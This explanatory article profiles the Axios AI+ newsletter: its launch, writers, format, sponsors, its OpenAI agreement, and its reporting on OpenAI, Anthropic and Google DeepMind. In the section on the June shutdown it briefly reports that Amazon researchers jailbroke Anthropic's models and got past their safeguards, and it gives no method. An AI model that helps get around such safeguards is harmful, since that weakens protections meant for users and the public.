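# The Axios AI+ Newsletter: Its Launch, Its Writers and Its Coverage of Frontier AI Companies

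## How the newsletter began and who has written it

Axios AI+ is a free email newsletter about artificial intelligence that the American news company Axios sends on weekdays. It took its present name on July 17, 2023, when it replaced Login, the company's general technology newsletter. The journalist Ina Fried wrote Login from its first issue and has written AI+ throughout, with a changing group of colleagues.

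Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz founded Axios in 2016 after working at Politico, and launched the site the following year from Arlington, Virginia. Newsletters were the core of the business early on. Allen, who had written the Playbook newsletter at Politico, started a successor called Axios AM, and by November 2017 the company reported 200,000 subscribers to 11 newsletters. Cox Enterprises completed its purchase of Axios in September 2022, in a deal worth $525 million that left Cox with 70% of the company and the founders and employees with the rest. Axios laid off 50 people, about a tenth of its staff, in August 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it cut its output by 22%, and its traffic rose 30%.

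Axios has trademarked its house style as Smart Brevity. An item opens with a sentence or two of news, followed by short paragraphs and bullet points. Most of these start with a bold stock phrase such as "Why it matters", "The big picture" or "Yes, but", so that readers can skip to the part they want. Most Axios articles run to fewer than 300 words, and the newsletters open with a word count and a reading time. AI+ has stayed about the same length, with stated word counts of 1,265 on July 24, 2023 (Axios, 2023), 1,068 on July 11, 2024 (Axios, 2024) and 1,236 on October 8, 2026 (Fried and Mills, 2026, *Longevity meets AI*). With five or six items in an issue, most get a couple of hundred words, which is not much for a dispute about what an AI system can do or how dangerous it is.

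Many of those items concern frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the newsletter's first weeks, the companies were still working out which of them belonged in that group. On July 19, 2023, Axios (2023) reported an interview in which Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the company's new Llama 2 model was not a "frontier model" and called Meta's models "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence. A week later, Axios covered a new industry forum on frontier models founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of existing models, so which models qualify changes as more capable ones are released.

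### From Login to AI+

Axios first sent its Login newsletter to subscribers on March 13, 2017. The last issue, on Friday, July 14, 2023, opened with the announcement that AI+ would replace it. Axios (2023) wrote that AI promised changes as deep as those of the smartphone or the internet, and that the new name would signal the technology team's focus on "the industry hurricane that is artificial intelligence". Axios wanted to be the reader's "most essential source" on how AI was changing life and work, and planned to cover the companies and products, the new discoveries and applications, the people steering the field, and "the many ways its innovations could go awry".

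That phrase, the last in the list, is the closest thing AI+ has to a founding promise about risk. It is broad enough to cover both a chatbot inventing a court case and a catastrophe. The announcement doesn't commit Axios to giving risk a particular amount of space, or to a view of which failures matter most. Under "Yes, but", it assured readers interested in other technology that social media, new gadgets and the power of the big companies would still get coverage. The rest of the item introduced some new regular features, including an interview series, and gave a new sender address for readers to add to their safe lists.

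Fried's own farewell, further down the same issue, better shows how she approaches the job. She went back to Login's first issue, for which she had interviewed Bill Gates, and assessed his predictions. She judged him prescient in talking up Microsoft's work in artificial intelligence and in warning again that the United States was not spending enough to prepare for a pandemic. He had also promoted virtual and augmented reality, which she thought had yet to live up to the hype. She was equally critical of Login itself, which had "spilled a lot of ink" on 5G phone networks that had not, so far, changed very much.

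She concluded that she loves technology, and that writing about it means tempering her enthusiasm with an awareness of the pitfalls. She named two of them, that technology can isolate people as well as connect them and that it can automate human biases. Both are familiar from the arguments of the 2010s over social networks and automated decisions. She did not mention the possibility that people might lose control of AI altogether. She invited readers to join her and a colleague, Ryan Heath, as they helped them understand the next big thing, "both its promise and its pitfalls".

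AI+ followed on Monday, July 17. On Wednesday, July 19, Fried told readers that she was still getting used to the changes, but that day's issue differed little from the last Login. It ran to 1,176 words, four fewer than the last Login, and opened with a story under the same heading, "1 big thing". Scott Rosenberg again edited it, and Bryan McBournie again copy edited it. The subject had narrowed, but less than the new name implied. All three main stories that day were about AI (Llama 2, Microsoft's prices for AI in its Office programs, and a call by the United Nations secretary-general for a global AI agency), but Login had already been moving toward AI. The main news story in its final issue was a two-year deal in which the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI.

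### The writers and editors

Fried worked at CNET from 2000 to 2010, covering Microsoft and personal technology, and then covered the mobile industry for the technology site All Things Digital. In 2014 she joined Re/code, a site that Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg had launched. She came to Axios in 2017 as chief technology correspondent, and her Axios author page, *Ina Fried*, still listed that title in March 2026.

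Heath had a background in politics and government when Axios hired him as its global technology correspondent. According to Roush's *Axios hires Heath to cover global technology*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, he worked for Australian newspapers, then spent seven years as a speechwriter in the British civil service before joining the European Commission's spokespersons' service in 2011. He then spent years at Politico, as a senior EU correspondent and later as editorial director of its live events arm. His early work for AI+ reflects this background. He reported two of the three main stories on July 19, the Clegg interview and the United Nations item. He and Fried also took turns as host. On July 24 Heath wrote the greeting, and Fried supplied the lead story, an interview with the chief executive of the software company SAP.

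Axios' author page *Ryan Heath* lists him as a co-author of every AI+ issue in the week of May 6, 2024, and of none after Friday, May 10. Roush reports in *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI* that Heath left after slightly more than a year at Axios to run communications at Robin AI, a legal technology firm.

Rosenberg, then managing editor of technology at Axios, edited the newsletter from the start. He also wrote articles, including one on how the builders of AI systems often cannot predict or explain what those systems do, which led the July 30, 2023, issue of *Axios AM* (Pandey, 2023). Megan Morrone had taken over as editor by April 29, 2026, when Axios (2026) thanked her for editing that day's issue. Axios' *Megan Morrone* describes her as editor of technology, with more than 20 years as a journalist, broadcaster and podcaster.

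Morrone has also written for the newsletter under her own name. She opened the July 11, 2025 issue with "It's me (Megan) back with you today" (Axios, 2025), so she had written it before. Her lead story was about ChatGPT's growing memory of its users, and she used her own account as an example. She had once asked the chatbot for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and it had remembered ever since that she did not like them.

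Roush (2026), in *Mills to cover AI for Axios*, reported on February 9 that Axios had made Madison Mills a senior AI reporter and Fried's new co-author on AI+. Mills had joined Axios in June 2025 to cover markets from New York, after anchoring programs at Yahoo Finance and working for Bloomberg TV. A former European Commission spokesman had been co-author in the newsletter's first year. Mills, a financial journalist, took the job at a time when AI companies were moving stock markets.

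Roush's notice also quoted VandeHei, the chief executive, who named AI's effects on business, society and work as one of three "once-in-a-generation changes" that Axios would concentrate on. He spoke of the technology's "life-enhancing or society-crippling capacities", which is much stronger language about the downside than the 2023 launch announcement's mention of innovations that "could go awry". Both statements are promotional and don't bind Axios's reporters.

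The sign-up line at the foot of the July 19, 2023 issue on the Axios site credits AI+ to Fried, Mills and two policy reporters, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi, although Mills did not join the company until nearly two years later. Axios evidently updates that line across its whole archive, so the greetings, bylines and editing credits inside an issue are a more reliable guide to who worked on the newsletter at the time.

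### AI+ Government and the policy reporters

Gold and Curi launched their own newsletter, AI+ Government, on Friday, September 12, 2025, as a weekly companion to AI+ on how governments regulate, buy and use AI. The first issue ran to 1,720 words, about 50% longer than a typical issue of AI+. It led with an interview with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It also advertised an AI+ Summit, one of Axios's live events, in Washington the following Wednesday. Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather edited the issue.

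Gold and Curi (2025) wrote in *Axios AI+ Government* that they were starting it because AI policy had outgrown Washington. State lawmakers were not waiting for federal agencies, Europe had its own rules, and competition with China was a factor in many of the debates. They listed nine topics their reporting would focus on, including the fight between state and federal regulation, government purchasing, jobs, antitrust and national security. They also planned to follow how decisions "made in the corridors of power" affect people of all ages and incomes.

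Axios may also have had a more commercial reason. On August 4, 2025, less than six weeks before the launch, it emailed subscribers to Axios Pro: Policy, a paid service for people who follow legislation and regulation closely, to say that it was removing the paywall from its policy coverage. Darcy (2025) obtained the email and quotes it in *Axios’ Quiet Retreat*. Axios said it would "fortify" its free policy newsletters and that the paid service's reporters would "now share their expert work" there. Darcy, who writes the media newsletter Status, saw this as a setback in the company's attempt to make money from inside information about Washington.

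A free weekly newsletter on AI policy is what such a plan would produce, and the timing fits, but the link is an inference. The email as Darcy quotes it does not mention AI+ Government. Gold and Curi presented the newsletter purely as an expansion, and their first issue does not mention Axios Pro. The two accounts are compatible, since Axios could have closed a disappointing paid product and moved the reporters to a growing subject, which seems likely to be roughly what happened.

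The main newsletter still covered policy under this arrangement. The AI+ issue of April 29, 2026 opened with a report by Curi and Gold that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around an official designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Axios' *Ashley Gold* lists her as a senior tech policy reporter, and Axios' *Maria Curi* describes Curi as a tech policy reporter covering regulators and the industry in the United States and abroad.

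In October 2026 Fried and Mills shared the top byline of AI+, and other reporters wrote individual items. In the October 2 issue, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), Mills wrote the greeting and Curi wrote the lead story, on the influence that a small group of researchers has inside the big AI companies. On October 8, Mills wrote the lead, Fried wrote the second story, and Bradley Olson wrote a third on OpenAI's results in mathematics. Fried and Mills still shared the top byline on November 24, when Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, introduced Mills to Axios AM readers as co-author of the weekday AI+.

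It is less clear what happened to AI+ Government, the policy newsletter, but Axios may well have folded it back into AI+. Axios (2026) was still publishing it on July 2, 2026, with Gold reporting. In November, the company's sign-up page did not list AI+ Government and credited AI+ to "Ina Fried, Madison Mills and Maria Curi", without mentioning Gold. The missing entry is weak evidence that the newsletter has closed, but the publication days are another hint. In March 2026, Fried's author page showed editions of AI+ from Wednesday and Thursday of one week and Monday to Wednesday of the next, but none from the Friday between, when AI+ Government was scheduled to appear. The October 2 issue of AI+, which led with Curi's story, came out on a Friday.

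## How an issue is put together and what pays for it

An issue of AI+ follows an order that has hardly changed since 2023. It starts with a greeting, in which one of the writers gives a first name and a line of personal news. Fried and Mills opened the October 8, 2026 issue with Fried "still breathing (barely)" after a playoff win by the Valkyries, a San Francisco basketball team. Axios also promotes its own events in the greeting, and Fried mentioned one that day. Late news sometimes appears there too, under the label "Situational awareness". On February 25, 2026, Axios reported there that Anthropic had softened its core safety policy. The lead story below it was about economists who think science fiction has too much influence on the technology industry.

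The word count and reading time come next. In thirteen issues from July 2023 to October 2026, the stated length ranges from 1,068 to 1,300 words. The longest, on September 18, 2025, led with one of Axios's own conferences. These are a handful of many hundreds of issues, not a representative sample, so shorter or longer ones may well exist. The reading times are less consistent. Axios called 1,240 words a five-minute read in June 2025 and 1,234 words a 4.5-minute read a year later, probably because it had started rounding to the half minute.

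The numbered items come next, starting with a lead item that is always headed "1 big thing", followed by one to three shorter stories. After them comes "Training data", a list of one-sentence news items, most of which credit and link to the outlet that reported them. The name is a pun on the text that AI models learn from. The list varies in length, with seven entries on July 26, 2023, and two on July 28. Some entries cover significant news, such as the July 26 item on OpenAI's withdrawal of a tool that was meant to tell AI-written text from human writing but often failed.

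The last item is "+ This". When Mills first wrote it, in February 2026, she told readers she had heard it was "meant to be fun and AI-related". Fried's choices have not always been about AI, and include mustard-flavored Skittles and a 40,000-year-old worm that scientists had revived. The issue then ends with thanks to an editor and a copy editor by name.

### What the labels do

Within each item, Axios's stock labels sort the sentences by function. The July 26, 2023 lead, on Amazon's plan to rebuild its Alexa voice assistant with generative AI, has four of the most common:

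- "Why it matters" gives the significance of the news. Here it was that Amazon could find a new use for more than half a billion devices with Alexa built in.
- "Driving the news" gives the event that makes it a story today. Axios had learned that Amazon would show the first signs of the new Alexa at a product event that September.
- "Between the lines" marks an interpretation, often of a company's motives. Amazon was counting on already being in people's homes, while its rivals concentrated on apps.
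- "Yes, but" introduces a limit or an objection. Generative AI makes things up, and Amazon had to be sure it would not open doors or start cars when it shouldn't.

A fifth label, "The bottom line", closes an item with the writer's verdict. The Alexa story didn't include it, since writers pick the labels they need.

Axios's labels, such as "Yes, but" and "Threat level", don't reliably indicate what follows. On May 7, 2024, Axios led with an item about Typeface, a startup that sells AI marketing software. Under "Yes, but", the company's chief executive said the more than $100 billion that companies spend each year on marketing services showed that the field was "still a little bit in the Dark Ages". That is a sales pitch, and the item includes no outside critic. Axios uses "Threat level" even more loosely. In February 2026 the label introduced news that Anthropic's Claude could connect to Gmail,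 and in October 2026 it introduced AI researchers' warnings of human extinction.

### Two issues compared

The issues of July 28, 2023 and October 8, 2026 are within ten words of each other in length, but the reporting in their lead items is quite different. The earlier issue led with the first of Axios's "Prompt" product reviews, which took up more than half the issue. Fried tried a bot from the transcription company Otter.ai that joins online meetings in the user's place. She sent it to a talk at Axios while she appeared on television, and to a newsroom meeting that overlapped with the talk. She also had it record her interview with the chief executive of Slack and write the news story. She said it did "a decent job", except that it credited her to Protocol, another publication.

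Fried worried more about what such bots would do to workplaces. People may speak differently when they have to assume a machine is recording them, and a user who gets the settings wrong can share a transcript, and even their questions to the chatbot, with everyone in the meeting. Otter also wanted its bots to speak in meetings eventually. Fried asked who would own an "InaBot" trained on her work if she left Axios, and Otter's chief executive conceded that nobody had settled such questions. She still concluded that the product could make her job easier.

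The 2026 lead is Mills's interview with Bryan Johnson, a technology founder famous for an elaborate regimen meant to prolong his life. It came from another Axios production, "The Axios Show". Johnson said he had gathered 4.2 billion data points on his health in five years, too many for any person to master, and that AI could help make sense of them. He also said he would never trust his health to an AI, because today's systems are "brilliant and dumb". Under "Why it matters", Mills called his view of AI and health "tested and well-honed", citing his success as a founder and his closeness to AI executives, which are weak evidence that the view has been tested.

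The Otter review showed readers what Fried had done and what went wrong, while the Johnson interview tells them what Johnson thinks. Two issues three years apart can't show that AI+ has moved from testing products to interviewing celebrities, and Fried's second story in the October 2026 issue was a report from a Microsoft laptop launch she had attended. But the later issue covered a narrower range of subjects. All three of its main stories were about AI, whereas the second story in the July 2023 issue covered four studies of Facebook and political polarization.

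"Prompt" was one of three regular features that Axios promised when it announced the newsletter. The other two were Human Intelligence, a series of interviews with people at the forefront of AI, and Flash Point, on conflicts between AI and other political, social and economic forces. None of the three headings appears in the issues of May 7, 2024, February 25, 2026 or June 4, 2026, so Axios has probably dropped them, though it is unclear when. It has still run similar articles without the headings. The Johnson interview would have fitted Human Intelligence, and Flash Point would have suited a February 2026 item reporting that the defense secretary had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow the military unfettered use of its model. The announcement did not mention "Training data" or "+ This", the features that lasted.

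### Advertisers and the AI+ Summit

AI+ is free to read, so Axios has to earn money in other ways. VandeHei, the chief executive, told Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, that he saw the company's local newsletters as "mostly ad-driven", with events and memberships as further income. AI+ appears to be funded in much the same way. Its advertisers are harder to identify, because the text of the archived issues names none. Axios may remove advertisements before it posts an issue on its site, so a frontier lab could have bought space in the email without appearing in the archive.

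The events are better documented. In July 2023, Fried asked readers whether they would be interested in a live version of AI+, and Axios held the first AI+ Summit in San Francisco on November 8 (Axios, 2023). A second followed within weeks in Washington, where Haddad interviewed Fried for a podcast, *AI+ with Axios chief technology correspondent Ina Fried* (Haddad, 2023). By 2026 the summit was a yearly series in Washington, New York and San Francisco.

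Two frontier labs, Meta and Anthropic, are among the sponsors Axios names in its write-ups of six summits. Meta sponsored the San Francisco summit in 2024 (Axios, *AI+ SF Summit*, 2024) and again in 2025 (Axios, 2025). Anthropic sponsored the Washington summit in March 2026 (Axios, 2026). The sponsor lists for New York in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), Washington in September 2025 (Axios, 2025) and New York in June 2026 (Axios, 2026) include no frontier labs. Neither OpenAI nor Google is on any of the six lists.

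| Summit | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 17, 2024 | Meta, Siegel Family Endowment, Kapor Foundation, Intuit, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Workato |
| New York, June 4, 2025 | BCG, Booking Holdings, Snyk, Varonis, Workato |
| Washington, September 17, 2025 | Center for Audit Quality, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intuit |
| San Francisco, December 4, 2025 | AstraZeneca, Atlassian, Bank of America, Meta, Securus Technologies |
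| Washington, March 25, 2026 | Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Allison, Anthropic, Build American AI, Skydio, UnitedHealth Group |
| New York, June 3, 2026 | American Innovators Network, Allison Worldwide, Bank of America, DXC Technology, Nasdaq |

Sponsors can get time on stage in conversations that Axios calls "View From the Top". In 2024 a Meta vice president used one to promote the company's AI assistant and its 600 million monthly users. In March 2026 Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a summit audience that included policymakers that over 70% of Americans wanted government to play a role in AI's future. Axios puts these remarks in a separate section of its write-ups, labeled as sponsors' content. Axios was also covering Anthropic as news that week, and the day after the summit it told AI+ readers that, according to insiders, the company's deal with the Pentagon might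 be revived.

AI lab executives can speak at Axios events even if their companies aren't sponsors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in Washington in September 2025, when Anthropic was not a sponsor. That December, at a San Francisco event that Meta helped pay for, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that AI might go "off the rails in some way that harms humanity". For the summit of December 3, 2026, Axios listed as speakers OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The speakers it had announced from sponsors were from two other companies, R1 and CNTR.

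Such names help Axios sell the events to sponsors. On its page for prospective sponsors, Axios lists Amodei and Hassabis among its notable speakers and advertises an audience in which 66% are directors or more senior. This gives Axios a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the people AI+ covers, whether or not their companies pay Axios.

The summits also supply the newsletter with stories. On June 4, 2026, the morning after the New York event, three of the four full items in AI+ came from the event. The head of the advocacy group GLAAD talked about bias in AI training data, Yahoo announced two products, and Hasbro said it would license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head and other characters. None of the three organizations was a sponsor, so there is no sign that anyone paid for the coverage. But two of the items were corporate announcements made at Axios's own event, and the Hasbro item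 probably would not have made the top three otherwise.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Axios's closest known tie to a frontier lab is a three-year agreement with OpenAI, which the companies announced on January 15, 2025. Axios reported that OpenAI would pay for new local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and let Axios build its own products and systems with OpenAI's technology. In exchange, ChatGPT would draw on Axios journalism to answer questions, with attributed summaries, quotations and links. OpenAI (2025) described the agreement as a content partnership plus funding for local news. VandeHei told Nieman Lab that the deal took six months to work out and that the sum was "significant". He wouldn't give a figure, but said Axios planned to keep the four newsrooms going if OpenAI stopped paying after three years.

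Neither company's announcement mentioned training. In *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI*, published in Columbia Journalism Review on August 13, 2026, the journalist Issie Lapowsky reported that Axios staff get free credits for OpenAI's business tools, and that Axios lets OpenAI train models on Axios's free published coverage. By then the companies had added nine more newsletters, for a total of 13. Allowing training is a bigger concession than the one in the announcements, because some readers may click through to Axios when ChatGPT quotes an article and links to it, but a model trained on the article need not mention Axios in its answers. AI+ is part of that free coverage, so OpenAI can presumably train on it too.

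OpenAI has practical reasons to want the deal. It said Americans were sending ChatGPT a million prompts a week in search of local news, and answering them depends on someone reporting that news. VandeHei suggested another motive to Lapowsky: "They need some wins." The companies still won't disclose the price or whether the agreement stops Axios from suing OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* argues that the lawsuit question matters more than the price, because other local newspapers are suing OpenAI over the use of their work. If Axios gave up the right to sue, the payment would start to resemble a settlement.

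The agreement raises a conflict-of-interest objection because Axios reports on OpenAI constantly, in AI+ and elsewhere, while OpenAI pays to start up part of Axios's business. An anonymous Axios employee told Columbia Journalism Review that the lack of transparency had made some reporters uneasy. VandeHei replied that the agreement is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write," he said. He thought readers should decide whether the coverage favors OpenAI or any other sponsor. Holly Moore, who runs Axios Local, said staff had relaxed once the company made clear that they did not have to use AI in their reporting, and called the arrangement "very much a business partnership".

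OpenAI did not address the conflict in its replies. Its vice president of media, Varun Shetty, called the partnership a strong example of AI creating new opportunities, and a spokesperson said the undisclosed terms were confidential.

Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition representing more than 3,000 newsrooms, argues that each publisher can gain by making its own deal with an AI company, but that the deal does nothing for the others. He says publishers as a group might do better in court. VandeHei partly agrees that one-off payments are not enough. He hopes Congress or the courts will create a general system of compensation, but thinks a young company that gives most of its work away is badly placed to fight for one.

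In Axios's favor, the OpenAI money goes to local newsletters and not, as far as anyone has reported, to the national technology desk that produces AI+. Nobody in Lapowsky's article points to a story that Axios softened, and she notes that Axios has kept covering damaging allegations against OpenAI. VandeHei's appeal to readers is the weak part of his answer, because they can judge whether the money has affected the coverage only if they know about the deal. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its stories about OpenAI unless they concern media deals.

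The surviving AI+ material fits that account. The February 25, 2026 issue mentions OpenAI twice, once for its software for managing corporate AI agents and once for banning a ChatGPT account that Chinese law enforcement had used, but contains no note about the agreement. Another AI+ item, in which Axios described OpenAI as "clearing the decks" for a stock market listing, has no such note at the end, and the October 2026 story on OpenAI's mathematics has none in its opening paragraphs. This is weak evidence by itself, because Axios could have put a notice in the emails and left it out of the archive.

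## Reporting on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

AI+ writers also report for the Axios site and Axios AM, where some of their biggest stories first appeared. A scoop by Fried, Mills or Curi is therefore not always an AI+ story, and two Axios accounts of the same events can differ a good deal in emphasis.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday, November 17, 2023, 14 months before Axios's agreement with OpenAI. Fried's account ran in the next day's issue of Axios AM, which Pandey (2023) hosted. Fried wrote that it was as if Apple had fired Steve Jobs after he launched the iPhone. She took the order of events from a public post by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in solidarity with Altman. She acknowledged that what had happened between Altman and the board was still "a mystery".

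Fried also reported that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the firing just a minute before the public did. She did not name her source. For Microsoft's response, she quoted a blog post by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said the company remained committed to the partnership but did not address when Microsoft had learned of the firing.

Within days, Fried and Rosenberg, then the editor of AI+, published an Axios article about an internal memo from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Lightcap told staff that the board had not acted over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (mjtsai, 2023), a blog's running collection of reports on the firing, quotes the passage.

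The memo is good evidence of what OpenAI's managers told employees, but weaker evidence of why the board fired Altman. According to Brockman, almost all of the management team found out only after the firing, so Lightcap was passing on an explanation of the board's decision.

Later reports collected by mjtsai support half of Lightcap's account. The journalist Eric Newcomer heard that some directors thought Altman had been dishonest with them, which fits a breakdown in communications. But Jon Victor and two colleagues reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, told staff that the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Reuters then reported that researchers had sent the board a letter about a dangerous discovery, but a source told The Verge that the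 board had received no such letter. Lightcap's denial about safety was still in dispute when Altman returned within a week.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, according to "sources familiar with the financials". It had grown more than 70% since the start of July, she wrote, and sales to businesses had more than doubled. She put Anthropic's at about $65 billion in July, which made the two rivals look roughly level. Under "Reality check", she warned that Axios had not been able to learn OpenAI's expenses. She had to revise the OpenAI revenue figure nine days later.

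On October 8, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion, not $70 billion, and acknowledged that Axios was among the outlets that had reported the higher figure. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a year, so it depends on what a company counts as a sale. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure came from information shared with investors, which had raised OpenAI's total to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

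Mills explained the accounting clearly, but she did not revisit her growth rates. If the July figure used OpenAI's usual method and the September figure used Anthropic's, some of the reported growth came from the change of method, and readers of the two articles cannot tell how much. Reuters confirmed the lower total through its own source, in a story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The Irish Times' headline, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), puts the responsibility on OpenAI, whereas Mills's mentions only earlier reports.

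Both of Mills's articles appeared on the Axios site, the second in the afternoon, after that day's AI+ had gone out. Neither quotes OpenAI or mentions its agreement with Axios.

### Anthropic

Most of Axios's reporting on Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 came from unnamed sources. The dispute began over the terms on which the military could use Claude, then the only AI model in its classified systems. Pentagon officials wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms, but not to allow mass spying on Americans or weapons that fire with no human involved.

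On February 13, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Three days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a senior Pentagon official in reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was close to designating the company a "supply chain risk", which would force military contractors to stop doing business with it. The official said the department would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Axios AM ran the story the same day.

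The story led AI+ on Tuesday, February 17 (Axios, 2026). It named one official, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who confirmed that the relationship was under review. It quoted nobody from Anthropic, but described the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as someone who "takes these issues seriously, but is a pragmatist". Axios did not attribute this favorable description of one side's negotiator to anyone, and published it while the negotiation was still under way.

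Axios' February reports proved accurate. On February 24, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported a deadline that the Associated Press then confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic told Fortune only that it had "continued good-faith conversations". Hegseth went on to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. In August a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The official's remark to Axios before the designation, about making Anthropic pay a price, fits the California ruling better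 than the appeals court's.

AI+ came close to taking a side on March 5 (Axios, 2026). It argued in its lead that the government was penalizing an American company "for its safety standards" and giving Chinese competitors an opening. All four people it quoted on the record, from an investment bank, an AI company and two policy organizations, supported some part of that argument, and nobody from the Pentagon defended the company's designation. Under the label "The other side," the newsletter reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had no such designation, which supported the same argument. Under "Yes, but," it did note that the Navy and the Pentagon had banned DeepSeek.

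The third item that day followed up on a report by The Information about a memo in which Amodei told staff that President Trump disliked Anthropic for withholding "dictator-style praise". Axios labeled its follow-up a scoop. It added a statement from an unnamed administration official that the memo could ruin the chances of a settlement. The official was a party to the talks and had an obvious interest in blaming Amodei if they failed. Axios balanced this with a source who said the two sides had been making progress.

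### The June shutdown

The second stage of the dispute is a better test, because Axios told the story twice on the same day. On Friday, June 12, the government put export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos and Fable, a version for general use that had been public for only a few days. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. A report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, prompted the controls. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards.

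The lead item in AI+ on June 15 (Axios, 2026) opened with Anthropic's side. An Anthropic source said the government had approved Fable's release, then gave the company 90 minutes to take it down without giving details of the threat. The item doesn't explain how a 90-minute deadline fits its timeline, in which the government called at 1 p.m. and sent its letter at about 5:30. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. The administration's complaints came near the end, under "The other side". The next item covered a letter from more than 40 security specialists, including Moussouris, who wanted the restrictions lifted.

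Curi's article on the Axios site that day, *They screwed us* (2026), by contrast, opens by attributing Anthropic's trouble to "an inability to communicate effectively". The title comes from an administration official, who also said that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork". Both versions quote the same source as saying that Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages", but the quote serves as a rebuttal in AI+ and is close to the thesis of Curi's article.

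Curi included Anthropic's answers. Officials said they had threatened export controls earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the organization was a global telecom firm and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic first responded to the Amazon report by saying it would do nothing because "this is not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

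Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, partly supports each account. Anthropic said it was complying, but it also called the vulnerabilities minor, said other companies' models could find them too, and called the order a "misunderstanding". An official could fairly conclude that the company didn't think it had anything to fix. But the statement also made the technical argument that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling a model over a narrow one would stop new releases across the industry. Curi's article gives much more space to the dispute over manners than to the technical argument.

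The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that much of the article relied on unnamed sources, and called it "the best collection of behind-the-scenes gossip I've seen" on the subject. That seems a fair description of its value and its limits. Curi's reporting soon had a more senior source. In a June 19 exclusive listed by Axios, Trump told "The Axios Show" that Anthropic had been a national security threat.

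The models came back on July 1. Two days later, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) filled in some missing details. According to a US official, Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reading the letter and realizing that it meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The official also said that Anthropic had tried to show that it had already solved the problem, but two government agencies found its changes inadequate and required more. That supports the administration's claim that Anthropic had underrated the issue. But security experts disputed Amazon's alarm, according to the article. The same official supplied most of the account of the negotiations, so that account is less conclusive than its confident tone suggests.

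### Google DeepMind

The Google DeepMind coverage relies much more on what the company chose to show or say. The second item in AI+ on May 23, 2025 (Axios, 2025) was about Veo 3, a model that generates video with dialogue and sound. Google had announced it that Tuesday at its developer conference, for subscribers paying $249 a month. Axios wrote that most people online could not seem to tell Veo 3's clips from human work, based on examples that Google and users had posted. Nobody had run a test, and people tend to share the good clips. One of the filmmakers Axios quoted was speaking in a Google promotional video.

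The item was more skeptical about where the model's abilities came from. Axios said it was unclear how Google had trained Veo 3, and cited a finding by the news site 404 Media that the model gave several users the same joke when they asked for a stand-up comedian. It also noted that OpenAI's Sora had once produced a plant nearly identical to one in a popular YouTuber's videos, a hint that OpenAI had trained on them. These were good questions about copying, but the item includes no answer from Google and no sign that Axios asked for one.

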